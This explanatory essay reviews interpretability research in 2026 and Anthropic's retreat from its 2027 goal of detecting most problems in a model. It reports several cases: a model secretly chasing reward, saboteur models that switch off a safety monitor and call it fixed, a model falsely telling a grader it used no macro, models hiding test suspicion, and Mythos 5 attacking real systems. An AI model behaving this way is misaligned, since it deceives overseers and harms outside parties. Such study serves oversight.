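By late 2026, interpretability tools could find some of the flaws that researchers had planted in a model, but in a demanding test that year the tools failed far more often than they succeeded. In commercial models, they mostly explained behaviour that people had already noticed. In the clearest exception, they detected that a model suspected it was being tested, though its answers did not reveal this.

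These are two different kinds of evidence, because researchers can measure a detection rate only for flaws they planted themselves.

### How activations become text

Many of the newest findings come from the natural language autoencoder, a tool that did not exist when Amodei wrote his essay. A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of active features, and they still have to work out what the features mean. The newer tool produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works:

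1. The researchers run a text through the model they want to study and record its activations at one token and one layer. Call this list of numbers h.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. It never sees the original text.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations from it. Call the result ĥ.
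4. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from its mistakes directly, while the verbaliser learns by trial and error, because training reinforces the descriptions that led to a better copy.

It is a little like one person describing a painting over the phone while another tries to copy it. If the copy is good, the description probably contained the right information.

At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers start by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure progress with the score

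1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. The summaries alone give a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the "grab it" couplet from the earlier circuit research, and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its second line. They then changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a sufficient strength, "mouse" and "house" became the model's most common endings, though the change succeeded only about half the time.

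Another experiment is closer to deception. A user asked for an odd number, while the system's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, it gave odd numbers much more often. However, the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

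### Why a readable explanation may be false

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to an accurate copy, whether or not the descriptions are true. One description of a passage about Korean history named a royal chronicle that isn't in the passage. Such errors usually relate to the passage's subject, presumably because they still help the reconstructor produce a roughly accurate copy. Deleting a false claim related to the subject reduced the copy's accuracy more than deleting an unrelated false claim did.

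The verbaliser is a capable language model, so its descriptions can include guesses. If the activations encode only that an email concerns a dismissal, it might add a motive that fits the story. Its early training may encourage this, because the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text would be "thinking about".

In checks of the tool's claims against the text, claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Claims about what the model believed or intended can't be checked this way, and they may also be false, since the tool can produce quotations that aren't in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends looking for themes and confirming them with an independent method.

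The researchers found little sign that the two copies had developed a private code. Rewording a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Activation oracles, a related tool, answer a researcher's questions about the activations. They can also make things up, and the question makes this worse by suggesting what to invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

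The Jacobian lens is simpler, and its output is probably less likely to be made up. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. For each layer, the lens averages these tables over many positions in text and uses the average as a fixed translation from activations into words. In the Dallas example, it should produce "Texas" partway through the model, before the model answers "Austin".

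Some positions add noise that distorts the average. An improved version that Anthropic described in October 2026 sorts similar activations into groups, fits a table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Still, a few words reveal less than a sentence would about what a model is trying to do. For example, "grader" might appear because the model is trying to deceive a grader or because it is marking homework.

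### Flaws that researchers planted

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured what natural language autoencoders add to an audit using a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden motive from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The model's developers had trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal what it was doing.

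An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model and used whatever tools the researchers allowed. To win, it had to go beyond noticing symptoms, such as chocolate in every recipe, and discover their common cause, which was that the model had learned about the biases as documented flaws and was exploiting them.

With a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder made success at least four times as likely, but a testable version of Amodei's goal might require success 90 percent of the time.

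Repeated attempts would help. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be between

1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 and 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80,

compared with at most 26 percent without the tool. But the auditors of a commercial model would have ten reports, most of them wrong, and no answer sheet to show which one to believe.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They chose one just before the model's midpoint because earlier work had found the reward-model features there. When they read a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. For Opus 4.6, the paper evaluates an autoencoder trained at that later point. In a real audit, nobody would know beforehand which layer held the important information, and training an autoencoder for every layer would be expensive.

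When the auditor could use ordinary search on only the text from the first stage of training, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was nearly a distraction. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. The new tool was most useful when the auditor had no incriminating text to search, which Anthropic thinks may often be the case in practice.

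The human researchers had another advantage over the tools in an earlier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur switched off the monitor's checks for misalignment and reported that the service was fixed. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to make their actions hard to detect.

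An automated agent tested the models with about 700 instructions, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He identified all five models correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

The automated agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts one by one, but its overall summaries left them out and they hardly affected the averages. Suppose that 20 of 2,000 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2. The average is

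(20 × 10 + 1,980 × 2) / 2,000 = 2.08,

which looks almost the same as the 2 that a harmless model might get. Bowman succeeded because he read the transcripts with the highest scores.

This is encouraging evidence about Anthropic's audits but hardly any evidence about interpretability, because the auditor found the saboteurs through what they did and wrote. The test was also small, and catching all three saboteurs is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 29 to 100 percent.

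Anthropic released the much larger AuditBench in March 2026. Its 56 models allow far more precise measurements. If an auditor succeeded with half of them, the plausible range for its true success rate would be roughly 36 to 64 percent.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to name. The Haiku variant had read documents that described its biases as a known phenomenon, so its activations could already contain a concept for the verbaliser to put into words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of gaming its tests came from rewards during training, without needing a document that described it. A habit like that might leave nothing in the activations that translates into a sentence such as "I exploit known biases".

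The saboteurs were even easier to detect because they sometimes wrote openly that they meant to harm the company. Treutlein and colleagues suggest three harder tests, in which the sabotage is subtle, the model hides its motives, or the model recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over. A model that did all three would resemble the kind that Amodei worries about most.

In other ways, the tests may have been harder than finding faults in practice. Both harmless models behaved more erratically than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated agent would have succeeded by itself if the comparison had been with the commercial version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers of the Haiku variant had also trained it to hide its motive, whereas many natural faults involve no concealment.

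In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested a simple probe on models they had trained to write secure code when a prompt mentioned 2023 and insecure code when it mentioned 2024. They built the probe from the difference between a model's activations after it answered "yes" and after it answered "no" when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but the researchers did not know whether it would work on deception that had arisen naturally.

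Audits can find behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one of the company's automated agents found behaviours described in the Claude 4 system card. In one of them, two copies of Claude Opus 4 that talked to each other for long enough very often began to express spiritual bliss. But anyone who reads such a conversation can see that it is odd. This result and the successes with planted flaws don't establish how often an audit would detect natural deception.

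### What the tools found in commercial models

In most of the cases that Anthropic has described, behaviour provided the first sign of trouble.

| Model | What happened | First sign | What interpretability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Its rate of misbehaviour in tests fell to zero | Results of behavioural tests | Evidence that recognising tests accounted for part of the fall |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It ignored surprising results from its tools | An automated behavioural audit | A likely mechanism |
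| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It answered English questions in other languages | Its answers | A clue that led to faulty training data |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It suspected tests without mentioning it | Descriptions of its activations | The discovery itself |
| Claude Mythos Preview | It broke a coding rule and denied it | Its code | Evidence that it meant to mislead a grader |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | It let suspicion of a test influence its choices | Remarks by earlier Claude models | An estimate of how often this happened |

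The first hint of a problem with Sonnet 4.5 did not come from interpretability, but suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised the rate of problem behavior from zero to about 8 percent, as Nanda's team recounted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also examines behavior and test recognition together. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested Sonnet 4.5 and three other models for sabotage of safety research and for whether they could tell a test from real use.

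The language problem in Opus 4.6 is the best example of a correct explanation, because the researchers could check it. The model sometimes replied in Russian to a question written entirely in English. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the question. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, and they found such data when they looked for it.

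The tool problem shows why a mention of deception needs careful interpretation. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate circuit analysis supported this.

Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but an automatic alarm for the word "deception" would have gone off whether or not the model had planned to deceive.

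### Suspicion that a model keeps to itself

Claude models had sometimes written that a scenario looked like a safety test, and Anthropic wanted to know how often they suspected this without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. They counted the model as suspecting a test if at least one description referred to one.

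In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, signs of suspicion appeared 16 percent of the time, although the model never voiced any. The figure was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, and less than 1 percent in real conversations on Claude.ai.

A rule that counts any one of 50 descriptions could raise many false alarms. If each description wrongly mentioned a test once in 200 times, the share of transcripts that counted by mistake would be

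1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

Random errors of this kind can't explain the results, because the figure for real conversations is low. The researchers also rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, and the signs of suspicion tended to become less common. When they steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, the signs increased or decreased accordingly.

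The 26 percent figure includes some descriptions that mention only that a task had the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems. A model could recognise that format without suspecting a trap, and the recognition might have come from the verbaliser rather than the model it was describing.

The method can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. If a suspicious remark took up 20 of a response's 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 would include part of it only about 18 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

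This is the best case of interpretability finding a problem that behaviour had not revealed. The researchers knew what to look for, since such statements had appeared in earlier models' outputs. The finding also gives less reason to trust other tests that found no problem.

### Strategic thinking in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its most capable model to date. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the model's system card, researchers examined it using sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The company used similar internal checks for Claude Opus 4.7.

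In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script indicating that it hadn't. Descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and included the idea that the line would mislead it. The model's written output mentioned neither the grader nor any intent to mislead it.

Anyone who read the script carefully could have seen the macro and the false line. Interpretability added evidence about the motive. A careless mistake and an attempt to deceive can look identical in a script, but developers should respond to them differently. Nobody can check the motive directly, so this case is less certain than the faulty Russian training data.

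### A problem that appeared after the assessment

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then AISI's normal practice, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for general releases were off. Anthropic investigated the model's alignment after AISI reported the incident.

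Anthropic (2026) rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in the system card for Mythos 5. In September, in the card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It kept that rating for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. The change shows that Anthropic learned something important from the behaviour of Mythos 5 after assessing it. It doesn't prove that the original audit missed the tendency behind the incidents, because a rating for catastrophic harm doesn't list a model's faults.

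AISI's investigators then recreated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

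A model's statement that it thinks it is in a simulation is therefore poor evidence that it would behave better outside one. Researchers would like to use interpretability to find out whether the model believed this justification or produced it to permit what it was going to do anyway. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

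### The latest system card

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic used interpretability much more routinely in assessing this model than in its work on Opus 4.6. For each transcript of the automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the model's internal state, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a substantial choice.

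Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5, all earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the card for barely estimating how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of audit transcripts, and never does so when it suspects a test. If suspicion influences 43 percent of the transcripts, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 57 percent, where the rate is

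0.02 / 0.57 ≈ 3.5 percent.

That would be a modest correction. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in one test, a pre-release version of the model considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If suspicion changed its behaviour in all those cases, the same calculation would give 0.02 / 0.04, or 50 percent, and the audit would barely constrain estimates of how badly the model might behave elsewhere. The model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the true correction is probably far smaller. Anthropic could narrow the range by rerunning the tests with the suspicion suppressed, as it did for Sonnet 4.5, and publishing the difference.

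Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The scores for Mythos 5.2 can't rule this out, because they come from the same kinds of tools the company would need to discover it.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less informative

The tools matter more when other evidence about AI systems weakens. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

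One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any earlier model had solved would take such a student about 6 minutes.

AISI also asked models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment tested how well models can do this when asked, so it doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

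OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. The researchers found that models that predict text better, and models with certain design changes, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Developers want most of these changes for other reasons, so they are unlikely to give them up easily. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

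Reasoning can also mislead the people or programs that read it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The invalid justifications in AISI's investigation create a similar problem, because a monitor that reads "these people are not real" may accept the claim without checking it.

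### How much better would the tools have to become?

Suppose that reading a model's reasoning catches 80 percent of dangerous plans, and that interpretability catches 30 percent of those that remain. The share that escapes both is

0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 percent.

If the reasoning comes to reveal only half of the plans, 35 percent go undetected. To bring that back down to 14 percent, interpretability would have to catch 72 percent of the plans that the readers miss, more than twice the share it caught before. The figures are invented, but they show that developers could end up with less oversight than they started with even if interpretability improves considerably.

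The same trend also makes the internal evidence harder to read. When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, all the intermediate steps are in its activations. A natural language autoencoder describes those activations one token and one layer at a time. It may also miss information that the model cannot express in words. Its inventors point out that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other tools could detect it.

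The amount of text to generate is a more immediate limit. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at about 500 tokens per description, would produce some 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and agents that work for hours or days produce far more text. Researchers therefore have to choose which passages to examine, usually because of something the model did. This helps explain why they so often noticed the behaviour first in the cases above.

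Developers could run tools that need less compute, such as probes, on far more text and use the natural language autoencoder only on the passages those tools flag. But the probes might miss a form of deception that nobody had anticipated.

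## What became of the 2027 goal inside Anthropic?

Anthropic did not include Amodei's goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the public plan that sets its safety deadlines. The February 2026 roadmap had an alignment goal due on 1 October of that year, and it gave interpretability a smaller role than Amodei had. Anthropic retired that goal on 19 October and did not replace it. During the same months, the company used interpretability on its own models more than ever.

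### A smaller goal with an earlier date

Anthropic hopes that publishing its goals will act as a "forcing function" on its own staff, many of whom have to coordinate across departments. It also hopes other developers will copy the practice. Its archive, *Previous goals* (2026), has the full wording of goals it has finished or changed.

Anthropic named the alignment goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that explains what kind of entity the company wants Claude to be. The goal was to keep the public Constitution up to date, check training data against it, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic would do these assessments before releasing any significantly more capable model and within a reasonable time of deploying certain internal models.

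Interpretability belonged to the assessments. The table compares what Anthropic wanted from it with what Amodei had wanted ten months earlier.

| | Essay, April 2025 | Roadmap, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What interpretability should do | "reliably detect most model problems" | add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" |
| Deadline | 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Stated confidence | None | Moderate, against high for the rest of the assessments |
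| What would count as failure | Missing half the problems or more | Telling the auditors nothing they didn't already know |

In a hypothetical model with 40 problems, behavioural tests might find 30. Anthropic would meet the Roadmap's aim if interpretability tools found one important problem that those tests missed. To meet Amodei's aim, the tools would have to reliably find at least 21 of the 40.

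But the Roadmap also calls for the tools to add to what staff have already found, which Amodei's sentence leaves out. If the tools found 25 of the problems, but all 25 were among the 30 that staff had already discovered, they would detect most problems and add nothing. The Roadmap's standard is more useful to a company deciding whether the tools are worth their cost.

Anthropic had probably met this part of the goal well before October. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported in May that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders had revealed that the model suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. The company's stated worry in February was that applying the techniques to a new model might take longer than the time before its release, in which case the results would come too late to affect the decision to release it.

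Anthropic didn't present the October date as a first stage on the way to 2027, though it could have been one. Its stated long-term goal was different. Unless jailbroken, released Claude models should rarely break the Constitution egregiously in real use in ways that Claude itself could detect. This goal excludes violations that Claude can't detect, for which a brain scan would be most valuable.

In July Anthropic revised the goal, but only to clarify when it had to update the public Constitution. The sentence about interpretability stayed the same.

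### Retired, not completed

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic wrote that it was retiring the goal "in its current form" while it spent more time considering which goals are most effective for alignment. It reported these results:

- **Interpretability.** It had become "an important part" of the alignment assessments, and all recent system cards featured evidence from it.
- **The Constitution.** The company had kept the public version up to date, and its automated assessment measured how well each model followed it.
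- **Deliberately misaligned models.** The company had used them to test its alignment arguments, "though not as extensively as we had intended".
- **Training data.** A check on a representative sample found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely. A later run also found nothing.

Anthropic admits a shortfall in its exercises with misaligned models, not in interpretability. In February it had high confidence in the other parts of the assessments but warned that it would need more of these exercises before it could call the testing thorough. It then did fewer than it intended. This weakens any claim about detection, including detection by interpretability, because such exercises are the main way to learn how many flaws an assessment misses.

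Anthropic's reason for dropping the training-data check is sensible, since there is little point in running a check that adds nothing. But it would be more reassuring if the company had also shown that the check could catch a problem. The plan had only been to look for egregious conflicts with the Constitution that Claude could recognise.

On the same day, Anthropic declared its jailbreak-finding goal complete, nearly three months early. Its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic could declare the goal complete because it had decided in February what it would compare. It had no similar test for "meaningful signal", so whether even a favourable result met that standard would have been a matter of opinion.

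Anthropic added two policy goals that day but no new alignment goal. One remaining goal partly serves the purpose of the interpretability goal. By 1 January 2027, the company wants to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. This would monitor what models do, and need not involve examining their activations.

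Anthropic removed the deadline, but the October version of the Roadmap still lists "systematic alignment audits" among the things the company expects to have in place by the time its models can do the work of large, top-tier research teams. It considers it plausible that models will reach that level as soon as early 2027.

Anthropic had promised in the Roadmap to try to avoid making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". It is unclear whether it broke that promise, because it doesn't explain why it did fewer exercises than planned. It had been more open in May about a late security project, when it extended the deadline by four and a half months and said it had decided to put the people and resources into other security work first.

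### How much of the August risk report depends on interpretability?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report better shows how far the company relied on its tools, because Anthropic had to argue in it that its models were safe enough to use. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

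The argument treats the risk as a sum over three kinds of misalignment. For each kind, Anthropic considers

(chance that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of the harm that nobody prevents).

An online outline of the argument, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, collects the company's verbal ratings:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Share not prevented |
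|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, for chance and harm together | | Low |

Amodei worried most about a model with a severe and general flaw that nobody has noticed. Safety from that risk depends almost entirely on such a flaw being very unlikely. Anthropic doesn't rate the harm it could cause and isn't very confident of preventing that harm.

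It gives four reasons to think the chance is low. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, showed no such flaw. When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards. And the alignment assessment of these models found no such flaw.

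Interpretability is used mainly in the last of these arguments, alongside behavioural tests. The others are based on experience and on how the models were trained. The contents list of Anthropic's February risk report includes the heading "Exploratory interpretability investigations", but none of the headings Anthropic lists for the August argument mentions interpretability. This is weak evidence, since the company had reorganised the whole argument. Still, interpretability seems to provide some of the support for the case, but not most of it.

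All four arguments also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If they had such abilities, the clean record of earlier models and a clean assessment would both be much weaker evidence. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

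The evidence for it is largely behavioural. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. A model that recognised the tests could have done badly on purpose, but Mowshowitz thinks the evidence from natural language autoencoders gives "some reassurance" on this point. This may be interpretability's most valuable contribution to the report, because it helps to show that the behavioural results are valid.

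He is less persuaded by Anthropic's view that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. He expects it would undermine them much more if a model were dangerously misaligned. He also doubts Anthropic's answer to the concern that its training has taught models to do well on the assessment itself, because people who know what they will measure tend to optimize for it. Claude raised the same concern in a review that Anthropic printed in the report. Amodei's rule about keeping scans out of training was meant to prevent this problem.

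### What monitoring missed

For misalignment that is known or appears only in certain situations, Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring. It argues that a model trying to do serious harm would probably have to try many times, and that the company would catch at least one attempt and respond. The logic is sound if the monitor's misses are random. A monitor that caught only 5 percent of attempts would still have a

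1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent,

chance of catching at least one in 60. If the monitor can't recognise that kind of attempt at all, more attempts make no difference.

The company's own record that summer was mixed. Mowshowitz points out that Claude had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI led it to look back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company's first search found three break-ins but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out that break-in in January, and it went unnoticed for about seven months.

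Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was thorough, but it came after the incidents, and these models weren't trying to hide. Day-to-day monitoring has to work even on models that might be trying to hide.

Anthropic lists four limitations of its assessment. Two are the ones already mentioned, evaluation awareness and context-dependent misalignment. The other two are that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Better interpretability could reduce most of these uncertainties, but it doesn't help predict how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave.

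The report's definition of misalignment is more revealing than the list. Under it, a computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, and if it could affect what the model produces. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's example of how someone might reach that understanding, "via powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". So in August 2026 Anthropic did not assume that it had tools good enough to settle whether a model was misaligned. A tool could detect most problems without providing full understanding, but the remark suggests that Anthropic did not believe Amodei's goal was nearly achieved.

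Outsiders have not been able to check much of this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but they worked only from the report itself and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did not.

### The interpretability team changes its work

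On 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey published an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that for most of its history the team had mainly pursued a long-term programme "aimed at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models". Over the previous year it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models at other levels of abstraction.

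The new priorities are to monitor models for misalignment they don't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise from their training.

Lindsey's main reason is that safety work now needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will affect a model's alignment later. He adds that this need is more urgent because models' written reasoning may become less informative.

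The incidents of 2026 also created work that hardly existed when Amodei wrote his essay. Claude and other models had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone had to find out why. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He also wants to explain the causes in terms the public can understand.

Lindsey does not mention Amodei's 2027 goal when describing the change. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, so pressures within Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

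### Lower ambition, or tools put to work?

This history can easily be read as a retreat. Amodei wanted tools that find most problems, the Roadmap's goal was only for them to add something useful, and by late October no alignment goal had a deadline. Six weeks later the team said that fully understanding models was no longer its main aim.

Anthropic published each of these changes and kept the old wording online. But neither version of the Roadmap's alignment goal mentions Amodei's goal, and neither does the notice that retired the Roadmap goal, so someone who remembered the essay would have to connect the two themselves.

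There is also good evidence that the tools had become worth using. In early 2025 the best demonstration was a game of finding one planted flaw. By late 2026 Anthropic's auditors were using interpretability on every major model, and it had revealed at least one thing that the models' behaviour had not. Anthropic was assigning its interpretability researchers to current audits and investigations, presumably because it thought they could contribute.

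Lindsey's reasons support this reading less than they first seem to, though, because most of them describe a need for the tools. Models are harder to monitor and have done things that require an explanation, and both would be true even if the tools had hardly improved. Anthropic probably started using the tools both because they worked better and because it needed them more.

The two readings also concern different ambitions. The team has moved away from full understanding, whereas Amodei's 2027 goal was detection. Monitoring models for unspoken misalignment is closer to that goal than taking them apart piece by piece. Finding root causes is further from it, because that work usually starts after somebody has noticed a problem. So Anthropic seems to have lowered its hopes for the complete "MRI", at least for the next year or two, while doing more of the work that the 2027 goal requires. However,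 it gave up a public commitment that others could hold it to.

Anthropic still has ambitious goals. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, sets out how the company defines success under its charter. The first of the five pillars is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". This is far more than Amodei asked of interpretability, but it doesn't specify a method or a date.

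The 2027 date has not passed. Read strictly, it falls on 1 January 2027, four weeks after Lindsey's update, and nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the company will have reached the goal by then. Amodei asked in September for an extra year or two, partly for interpretability work, so he evidently didn't think that work was done. On the more generous reading, the company has until the end of 2027, which is about 13 months after the update and within the 6 to 18 months in which the team hopes its new research will be useful.
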